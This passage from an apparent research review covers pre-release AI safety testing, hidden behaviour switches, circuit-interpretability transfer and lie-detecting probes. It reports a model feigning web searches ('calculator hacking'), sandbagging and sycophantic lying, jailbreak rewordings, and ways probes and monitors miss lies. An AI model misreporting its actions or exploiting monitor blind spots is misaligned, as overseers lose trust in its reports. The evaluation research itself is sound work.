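Before release, a model has no conversations with real users, but its developer can test it on conversations users had with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and retrospectively made similar predictions for earlier models. Across these models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model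 behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, which kept the model and the prompts the same. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A representative test therefore needs tools and software that match those around the live model, as well as realistic prompts.

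According to OpenAI, the method also cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviours, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behaviour, then uses the pattern among the riskiest queries to predict what will happen with far more queries. This assumes that the test queries capture the behaviour of the extreme cases. If none of them comes near the point where the model switches mechanisms, the estimates would not reveal the switch.

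### Whether ordinary models resemble the worst case

One can object that Srivastava invented these models to make evaluation fail. Srivastava concedes that the bounds "do not imply typical trained models exhibit latent conditioning" (a hidden switch of this kind).

Some of its assumptions are ordinary, however. A feature can easily be rare in tests and common in use. In one of Srivastava's examples, a benchmark contains few toxic prompts but some users write mostly in toxic language. Even a perfectly representative sample of all use could mislead such a user, whose own δ is close to 1. This doesn't require deception, although a model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them would come especially close to the worst case.

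The assumptions that the model behaves perfectly when z is 0 and terribly when z is 1 are less typical. The small Gemma model in the addition experiments became less accurate as the numbers got longer, so an evaluator who tried medium-length sums would have had some warning about long ones. Many natural changes of mechanism are probably gradual like this. But an evaluator who looks only at the overall pass rate, and not at how results vary with length, would miss the warning.

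DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a possible example from a released product. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no politically sensitive words. Adding words that are sensitive in China but irrelevant to the coding task raised the rate in some cases, for example to 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike cautioned that the increase is a long-run average and that the model won't write insecure code every time the words appear (The Hacker News, 2025).

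Taken at face value, these figures give an L of about 0.08. Someone who always works in this setting (δ = 1) faces a risk about 8 percentage points higher than in the baseline test. That increase could matter a great deal for an industrial control system, but it is much smaller than the increase for a model that is safe in tests and always harmful outside them. CrowdStrike's figures also don't show whether the model switched mechanisms or used the same one with worse results.

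The 8 points may be an overestimate. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out a particularly bad result, and the test design gives this suspicion some support. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike tried 50 coding tasks with 121 trigger-word configurations and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 250 runs per configuration. If the true rate were 19% for every configuration and the runs were independent, the worst configuration would still show about 25% by chance. A fresh set of runs on the Tibet prompt alone would show how much of the increase is real.

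So ordinary models can meet the conditions that make a clean record misleading, but the hidden risk depends on the size of L, which we can't learn from the record. Srivastava's bound is best used to judge whether we would have noticed a hypothetical switch, given how rare it is in our tests and how common it is in use.

### Testing each region separately

If evaluators can label the input regions that matter, they can correct their risk estimate without matching the number of tests in each region to its share of use. In this method, called stratified sampling, they test each region, estimate its failure rate rₖ, and calculate the overall risk as R = Σ wₖrₖ, where wₖ is the region's share of inputs in use.

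For example, suppose 80% of requests to the toy assistant arrive in chats and 20% in longer tasks, and evaluators run 500 tests in each setting. If the assistant passes all the chat tests and fails all the task tests, its estimated overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 20%. If it passes every test, the 3/n bound is 0.6% in each setting and therefore 0.6% overall. For 95% confidence that both bounds hold at once, each rises to about 0.74%, and so does the overall bound. That is looser than the 0.3% bound from 1,000 unsorted tests, but it applies to the mix of requests that users send.

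Testing in this way is especially efficient when the risky region is rare in use. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of its use. A solver, software that reasons about all inputs in a region at once, proves that the monitor works on everything below 50. Each test inside the rare region is therefore 176 times more informative than a test drawn from overall use. A thousand clean tests there would put an upper bound of about 0.0017% on the monitor's overall failure rate, and ordinary sampling would need about 176,000 clean tests to reach the same bound. No solver can provide such a proof for a large language model, so evaluators also have to test the common regions and accept the uncertainty that remains there.

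*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which evaluators can even change which tasks they favour as results come in. They weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of task x in use and Q(x) is its probability in testing. If longer tasks make up 20% of use and 50% of tests, and chats make up the rest, a failure in a longer task counts as 0.4 failures and a failure in a chat counts as 1.6. The evaluators must know this ratio, and it must have an upper limit.

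Reweighting is unreliable when the test set contains very few inputs from the region, so evaluators have to choose tests that include enough of them. In the earlier example, the ratio for inputs with z = 1 is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000. In 90% of runs of 1,000 tests, the evaluator sees no such input and estimates the risk at zero. One failure would raise the estimate to 2,000/1,000, or 200%. The estimates average out to the correct 20% over many runs, but hardly any single run gives a usable answer.

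Li and colleagues developed their method for records that contain failures. Developers can often fix a failure they have seen, so the chance that the next input will produce a new kind of failure may matter more. In an experiment with real sessions of AI coding agents, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%. Evaluators can check the result after each test and stop once it is good enough, without invalidating the guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't account for how severe the unseen failures might be, and it covers only the target distribution of tasks that the evaluators specify.

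All these repairs require labels that capture the switch. Separate results for chats and tasks work for the toy assistant because z follows exactly that division. If z were instead 1 whenever a task involved the user's own files, and no test task did, the separate results would be as misleading as the overall one. Within each labelled region, the switch must be on as often in the tests as in real use. Evaluators can't check this without knowing something about the trigger, although testing on samples from real use makes it more likely to hold.

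### How current tests measure up

Kaur names three conditions for using a test to draw conclusions about a model's behaviour in use. Statistical sufficiency means that the test is large enough to detect the differences that matter. Distributional validity means that the test inputs represent those the model receives in use. Structural generalization means that a good result reflects a general safety property rather than just familiarity with the particular prompts. The 3/n rule concerns only statistical sufficiency, and the hidden switch violates distributional validity.

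Whether current tests are large enough depends on how rare the harm is. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. A model that causes harm on 1% of such prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing all of them, but at a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 59%. To keep that chance below 5%, evaluators would need 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Of the eight test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995.

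Comparing two models takes more data. If one model causes harm on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, each of the eight suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. Evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts per model to raise that chance to 80%. Kaur assumed these harm rates because published estimates are scarce, so the calculations show what each suite could detect, not how safe any model is.

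Many benchmarks are also effectively smaller than they look because they contain groups of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will often refuse the rest. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. After a clean run, the 3/n rule would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate.

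Kaur examined distributional validity by comparing AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same result. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems, because the real queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

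For structural generalization, Kaur cites published attacks rather than running new tests. These attacks reword a request in the past tense, translate it, encode it or place it in a role-play, and they succeed against models that refuse the original wording. Kaur recommends that evaluators report how consistently a model responds across such variants, and how much better it does on familiar attacks than on new ones. For the toy assistant, this would mean adding harmful requests that contain no listed word to the tests, both in chats and in longer tasks.

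## Whether a circuit found on some prompts explains others

Testing a model on reworded requests covers only the wordings that someone thought to include. If evaluators know the circuit that produces the model's refusals, meaning the parts of the network responsible for them, they could also predict how it will respond to wordings nobody has tried, provided that the model uses the same circuit for those wordings.

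### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit researchers treat a network as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one can feed into the other. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has around a million. A circuit is a small subset of a network's edges.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way to choose the subset of edges. Researchers write a set of prompts for one task and pair each with a corrupted version that removes the clue to the answer. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they replace the second "John" with a random third name, so that the sentence no longer favours "Mary". For each edge e and prompt x, they calculate a score s(e; x) that estimates how much the model's preference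 for the right answer changes when that edge carries activity from the corrupted prompt. They average each edge's scores over all prompts, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a faithfulness threshold, usually 80%, on held-out prompts.

Faithfulness here is a finer measure than a count of correct answers:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the average margin by which the model scores the right answer above the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the margins are 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty model, faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit's margin is larger than the full model's, and it can fall below 0.

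The averaging step assumes that the model uses the same mechanism on every prompt. Suppose edge a scores 1 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest, edge b scores 1 only on the other 10%, and edge c scores 0.2 on every prompt. The averages are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. A circuit limited to two edges keeps a and c and drops b, the most important edge on 10% of the prompts. If the prompts instead divide evenly between a and b, both edges average 0.5 and stay in the circuit, although no prompt relies on both. Either way, the procedure returns one circuit without checking whether the mechanism is the same across prompts.

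### An early test on changed prompts

The Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification, became a standard test case after researchers published a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. On their account, some attention heads detect the name that appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts on which this algorithm should fail. One kind adds "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink, so both names appear twice and discarding repeated names leaves none. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" to "John" with a probability of about 89%. The circuit on its own did better than the model, with a faithfulness of 1.29, which rose to 2.59 when the prompt mentioned Mary three times.

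The high scores came from the way researchers test a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it. In the original prompts, only the second "John" mattered to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit contains no path to those heads from other names. On the new prompts, the ablation therefore hides the repetition of "Mary" and leaves only the repetition of "John", which is enough to identify the right answer. The full model does not solve the new prompts this way. Some of these heads divide their attention between the two repeated names, and the model is less sure of its answer.

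Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. They found the same 26 nodes, with 10 edges added to the original 110 for the double "Mary" and 20 for the triple. They concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Its parts do, but anyone relying on the three-step description would have expected the model to fail on prompts where it mostly succeeds, and the original circuit would have led them to overestimate the model's confidence.

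### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested the averaging problem by mixing two tasks, addition (such as "10 + 50 =") and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model must name the object in one of the boxes. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on each task alone and on an even mixture of the two.

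| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit was useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit was useless for addition, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks worked well on both. The mixture circuit was mostly a union of the other two: 28% of its edges were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The same pattern held for other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other ways of scoring edges.

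High faithfulness therefore does not show that a model uses a single mechanism. A circuit is faithful if it contains the parts the model uses on each prompt, and those parts may differ between prompts. In the toy assistant, a circuit containing rule A, rule B and the switch between them would be perfectly faithful. An evaluator who called it "the refusal mechanism" and studied it only in chats would still be wrong about longer tasks.

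### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

Addition and entity binding are different tasks, so Rai and colleagues next looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the kind of words. For example, they turned "John gave a drink to" into "John was given a drink by", or replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from a related variant. They counted the transfer as a failure if the related variant's own circuit was more faithful on those prompts by more than the estimated noise.

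| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. This share depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding. In the other three tasks, 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways, including every pair from the task of completing a repeated sequence of names. The criterion is also strict, since any drop larger than the noise counts as a failure.

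Faithfulness sometimes dropped sharply. In tests on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used lists of eight boxes and asked about a different position each time. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer and circuit overlap both decreased steadily with the distance between positions, so an evaluator who checked only neighbouring positions would have seen little sign of the drop.

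In Llama, the first and eighth positions were the only entity-binding pair for which transfer failed in both directions. This is a little surprising, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that position controls the answer at both the beginning and the end of a list. Their lists were longer, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, the model may use a positional method at both ends but carry it out with different heads, in which case the failed transfer would not indicate a change of algorithm.

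Two papers on subject-verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are", seem to contradict each other. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into groups by sentence template. It concludes that the model relies on different circuits for different templates, and questions whether adjusting a task's circuit can reliably steer the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested whether an agreement circuit still worked when the sentences changed, and mostly it did. On most of six altered versions of a template, the circuit scored between 81% and 88%, compared with 83% on the original. It also worked with new subjects and verbs, but not when an adverb came just before the verb. The two papers could both be right, because the first compared which edges matter and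 the second compared what a circuit can do.

### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same circuits. In their main task, copying, the model is given A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They studied five Pythia models, which are open research models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three searches per condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

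In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared on average only 39% of the edges that appeared in either. Two circuits from different bands shared 37%, so nearly all of the difference between them would have appeared without any change in word frequency.

The tests of function found almost no specialization. The researchers added the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit to the edges that all five conditions shared. The added edges raised accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also copied internal activity from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the same four models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, and it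 made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". They attribute it to the model having several routes that can do the same job. A search that removes edges one at a time has to keep one of these routes, and small differences between the prompts can determine which one. The one real effect of word frequency was that the models settled on their answer in later layers when the words were rare.

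A common but looser test can hide how incomplete a circuit is. If a component has one edge in the circuit, the looser test keeps all its outgoing edges, including those that the search rejected. For the edges shared by all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. An evaluator using the looser test could easily conclude that the shared edges were the whole mechanism.

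To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small networks on a task with two rules and a switch, much like the toy assistant. One cue at the start of the prompt meant the network should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven networks learned both rules, and in six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. When the researchers ran their usual tests on these six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (a transfer of −6%, compared with 81% to 97% between frequency bands), and circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule.

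This control makes the main result much more convincing, but it used tiny networks with an unusually clean switch. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the tests would detect mechanisms that compete naturally in a language model. Their main experiments cover one model family and one kind of variation, and they repeated only part of the analysis on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where circuits again transferred well. The method also ignores where in the text an edge acts, so two mechanisms that used the same edges at different positions could look like one. Nor can it distinguish different features inside one component.

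### How many circuits one task has

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits for the same prompts. They found one circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits each had 100% accuracy but shared only 96 of 2,351 edges (4.1%). Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared every time, compared with 20 edges without the penalty.

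This doesn't necessarily contradict the shared core that Makou and colleagues found, because the two measures differ. An edge belongs to the core if it appears in three of five conditions, which is much easier than appearing in all of 20 searches. The circuits also had to meet different requirements. Chen and colleagues required only that a circuit rank the right name above the wrong one, while Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that matched the model's probabilities for every possible next word. More circuits can meet the first requirement because it covers less of the model's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues tried both requirements with another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% for the first and 34% for the second.

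Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active during normal operation and are not just backups that take over after damage. Their own figures give reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the few edges the circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing. In both cases, the model could not fall back on the second circuit.

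Another of their results supports the concern about averaging. They found three edges that could do the Mary-and-John task with 87% accuracy on their own, and when they banned these edges, the search failed to find a good circuit. But when they separated sentences that mention Mary first from sentences that mention John first, the search found a good circuit for each group without the three edges. The three edges were therefore essential only to a circuit that had to handle both word orders.

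### Different tasks with overlapping circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that whether circuits for different tasks differ more than circuits for the same task depends on the size of the components. The study covered five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of the components that appeared in either. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

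Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits made of larger parts. Ablating a task's own neurons did about 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. But these circuits varied from one prompt to the next, and the neurons that appeared on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. We therefore learn little about what is special to a task from the larger parts, or about the task as a whole from individual neurons.

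The circuits also depended on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that overlapped by only 23%, whereas one of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits that overlapped by 56%. An evaluator who compared circuits from different methods could therefore mistake a difference between the methods for a change in the model's mechanism.

The heavy overlap is compatible with the finding that addition and entity-binding circuits fail on each other's task. Ablation tests whether a task needs a circuit's parts, while faithfulness tests whether those parts are enough. Two tasks can both need the same MLP layers and still depend on different connections between them. An evaluator who ablates a circuit for a dangerous skill and sees the skill disappear should therefore also check whether unrelated skills still work. Li and Subramani note that their results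 apply less directly to interventions that adjust a direction in the activations instead of switching off whole components.

### What a failed transfer shows

Structural difference is weak evidence that the mechanism changed, since repeated searches on one kind of prompt can produce it. The figures from Rai and colleagues also support this. The median overlap was 54% for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred only one way. It was lower, at 45%, for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but overlap alone could not have shown which of the other 129 pairs transferred both ways.

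A transfer that fails in both directions is much stronger evidence, because each circuit lacks something that the other kind of prompt needs. The same thing happened in the networks with two known rules. The results for the seven pairs are still somewhat uncertain, because Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture how much a circuit changes when the search is repeated. Makou and colleagues repeated their searches and found that accuracy hardly changed, though they used a different search method and other models.

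The most common result is one-way transfer, where a circuit found on one set of prompts explains a second set, but a circuit found on the second does not explain the first. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that the two may partly overlap. Addition seems to be an example of containment. In Llama, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work on sums of three. Llama may use a single method for both, with an extra step for sums of three.

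The copying experiments suggest that circuit size could also explain why circuits transfer better in one direction. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rare words had 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words had only 72% accuracy on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On the agreement task, where rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, the direction of the gap reversed in four of the five models. Size cannot explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues in quite the same way, because they gave every circuit in a model the same number of edges. But in a circuit found on an easy variant, some of those edges may hardly matter, while a harder variant may need the full number.

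The 20-point gap is a problem for an evaluator even if the model uses the same mechanism on both kinds of words. The circuit is a reduced copy of the mechanism, and the search may have removed something that only the harder prompts need. A circuit that fails to transfer does not adequately explain the model's behavior on the new prompts, but further experiments are needed to find out why.

Circuits can transfer in both directions even if the two kinds of prompts use different mechanisms, because one circuit can contain both, as the mixture of addition and entity binding did. This is less likely with smaller circuits, which have less room for a second mechanism. Swapping internal activity between the two kinds of prompts, as in the copying experiments, is a more direct check.

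### Assigning different algorithms to different inputs

If one explanation does not fit all inputs, researchers can use several and state which inputs each one covers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* took a first step by finding the largest set of inputs for which every swap of internal activity between them gave the result that a proposed algorithm predicted. This standard was strict, because a single failed swap kept two inputs out of the same set.

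Pîslar and colleagues, who studied the addition of three numbers in GPT-2 small, relaxed this standard and allowed several algorithms at once. They give the example of a network that starts by adding the first two numbers when the first number is 3 or less, starts with the last two when it is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when it is larger. They assign inputs that fit none of the proposed algorithms to a "trivial model", which specifies only that the output is the total. This is always correct, but it doesn't explain how the network finds the total.

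They measure an explanation's strength and its faithfulness. Strength is the share of inputs that it explains, or 1 − |Δₖ|/N, where N is the number of inputs and |Δₖ| is the number left to the trivial model. Faithfulness is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swap tests whose results the explanation predicts correctly. An explanation that leaves every input to the trivial model is perfectly faithful but has zero strength. Assigning every input to one detailed algorithm gives full strength but usually lowers faithfulness.

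To divide the inputs, the researchers choose a target accuracy. For each algorithm, they then test swaps between every pair of inputs and rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed. Starting from the top, they add inputs to that algorithm's set as long as its average accuracy meets the target. They assign the largest set to its algorithm, then repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

On a second task, with 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", no single algorithm explained more than about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. One combination of algorithms explained 75% and another 88%. With a threshold of only 80% accuracy, however, each algorithm alone explained all the inputs. An evaluator who accepted that threshold would have had no reason to suspect that more than one algorithm was needed.

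These combinations do not necessarily reveal separate mechanisms. The researchers examined one layer at a time, and some of their candidate algorithms describe different stages of the same calculation. At layer 7, for example, the network may already have added the first two numbers for one input but not yet for another. It could be applying the same steps to both inputs but completing them at different layers, much as the Pythia models settled later on rare words.

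The method also doesn't predict which algorithm a new input will use. Pîslar and colleagues could test all 1,000 sums and all 64 expressions, so they had no new inputs. Evaluators can't test every request to a language model, so they would need a rule that predicts the algorithm, such as "short requests use the first algorithm", and would have to test it on requests they hadn't used to find it.

### What evaluators can claim about untested prompts

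Suppose evaluators find a refusal circuit on 600 harmful chat requests, and its faithfulness on held-out requests of the same kind is 0.9. They can claim that the circuit reproduces, on average, 90% of the model's preference for refusing such requests. If the held-out requests are a random sample, the average should also apply to similar requests they haven't tried.

Average faithfulness doesn't show how well the circuit explains any particular request. An average of 0.9 could mean that faithfulness is 0.9 on every request, or that it is 1 on 90% of requests and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the model may use a different mechanism on the remaining 10%, so evaluators should report how the scores are distributed. Faithfulness also measures how closely the circuit matches the model, not how safe the behaviour is, so if the model complies with some harmful requests, a perfectly faithful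 circuit will comply with them too.

To extend the claim to another input region, such as requests in the middle of a longer task, evaluators need to run a transfer test there. This can take fairly few prompts, since Rai and colleagues used only 200 test prompts per variant. If the circuit remains faithful, evaluators can predict refusals in that region from what they know about the circuit, although it might still contain a second mechanism. If the circuit is not faithful there, they should withdraw the claim for that region, even if they can't tell whether the mechanism changed or the search missed something. The position experiment is a reason to test regions far from the original prompts as well as close ones.

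A circuit supports only a conditional prediction about kinds of inputs that nobody has sampled, which is how the model will respond if the same parts still control refusal there. The research so far gives no general estimate of how often that condition holds. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, on tasks that could usually be scored from a single word or number. A refusal during a long agent task depends on far more text, and perhaps on several earlier decisions.

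An honest report might read: "This circuit reproduces 90% of the model's preference for refusing harmful chat requests in English, 85% for role-play versions of the same requests, and 40% for requests during agent tasks. We therefore do not use it to predict refusals in agent tasks. We have not tested other languages."

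## Whether a lie-detecting probe works outside its training data

Finding the circuit behind a lie would be much harder than finding the one that picks "Mary" over "John". A probe is easier to build, because researchers need only the model's activations on labelled examples of honest and deceptive text. It also takes little compute to run. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Geometry of Lies* that a probe might also catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

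*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help auditors alongside other tools, which they could do even if they responded to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. The strong hope is that they support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal. Both hopes depend on detectors working outside their training data, because researchers have no examples of the lies that worry them most, those told by a highly capable misaligned model.

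### Training and scoring a probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for training a lie-detecting probe. The model processes the same statement twice, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once with instructions to pretend to be an honest person and once with instructions to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers discard the activations from the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the finished statement is true. The remaining activations differ only because the instructions differ.

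The probe is a list of weights w, one for each number in an activation h, and its score is s = w · h + b, where b is a constant. Researchers usually average the score over the tokens of a response. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways to find w. The first subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. The second is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the scores predict the honest and deceptive labels as well as possible. Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations, and a response scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction.

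Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest response. If two lies score 5 and 2 and two honest responses score 3 and 1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A monitor also needs a threshold, which can fail in a new setting even when the probe ranks lies against honest answers as well as before. If every score falls by 10, the AUROC is still 0.75, but a threshold of 4 catches no lies. Al Zami and colleagues found a case like this in Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies by four open models. A probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ranked one kind of lie well but flagged none of those lies at the benchmark's threshold.

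### From plain facts to strategic lies

The best-known success came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe only on short factual statements with paired instructions. It transferred very well to scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

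They also reported catching at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected the error, the share of lies caught in role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the error doesn't affect the evidence that the probe's ranking transfers.

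The same recipe gave much more uneven results in a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B. Natarajan and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.984, on a game in which the model had to convince others of a lie, down to 0.374, on the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to lie about things they know. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the paired instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Choosing the best instruction pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC across ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.797, but using the best single pair for all ten raised it to only 0.721. An evaluator who doesn't know what kind of lie a model will tell should expect an average closer to 0.721.

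In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about whether the company had known of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect the probe was reacting to a mismatch between the answer and the role, which called for protecting the company.

A probe can transfer perfectly to new subjects for reasons unrelated to lying. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history, and each had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. But every lie came from a prompt that set up a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt.

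### Five kinds of truth and two difficult kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more systematically, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. They also built two datasets of lies:

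- For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a certain answer. If the model changed its answer to match, they counted this as a lie.
- For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A false statement was then what the user expected, so they counted true statements as lies.

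Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind, and the probes trained on the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data. But they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. It had probably learned partly to follow literal truth, since true statements were labeled as lies in its training data.

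A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So the model's activations contain a direction that works for all of them, although training on one kind of truth at a time did not find it. After removing the general directions, the researchers still found others that worked for one kind of truth but hardly at all for the rest. They conclude that the model has both general and specific truth directions, and many in between.

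This reconciles earlier findings that had seemed contradictory, but it is less helpful to an evaluator facing a new kind of lie, because the joint probe worked on sycophantic lies after being trained on examples of them. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

To explain which probes transfer, they compared the directions of probes A and B with this formula:

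similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

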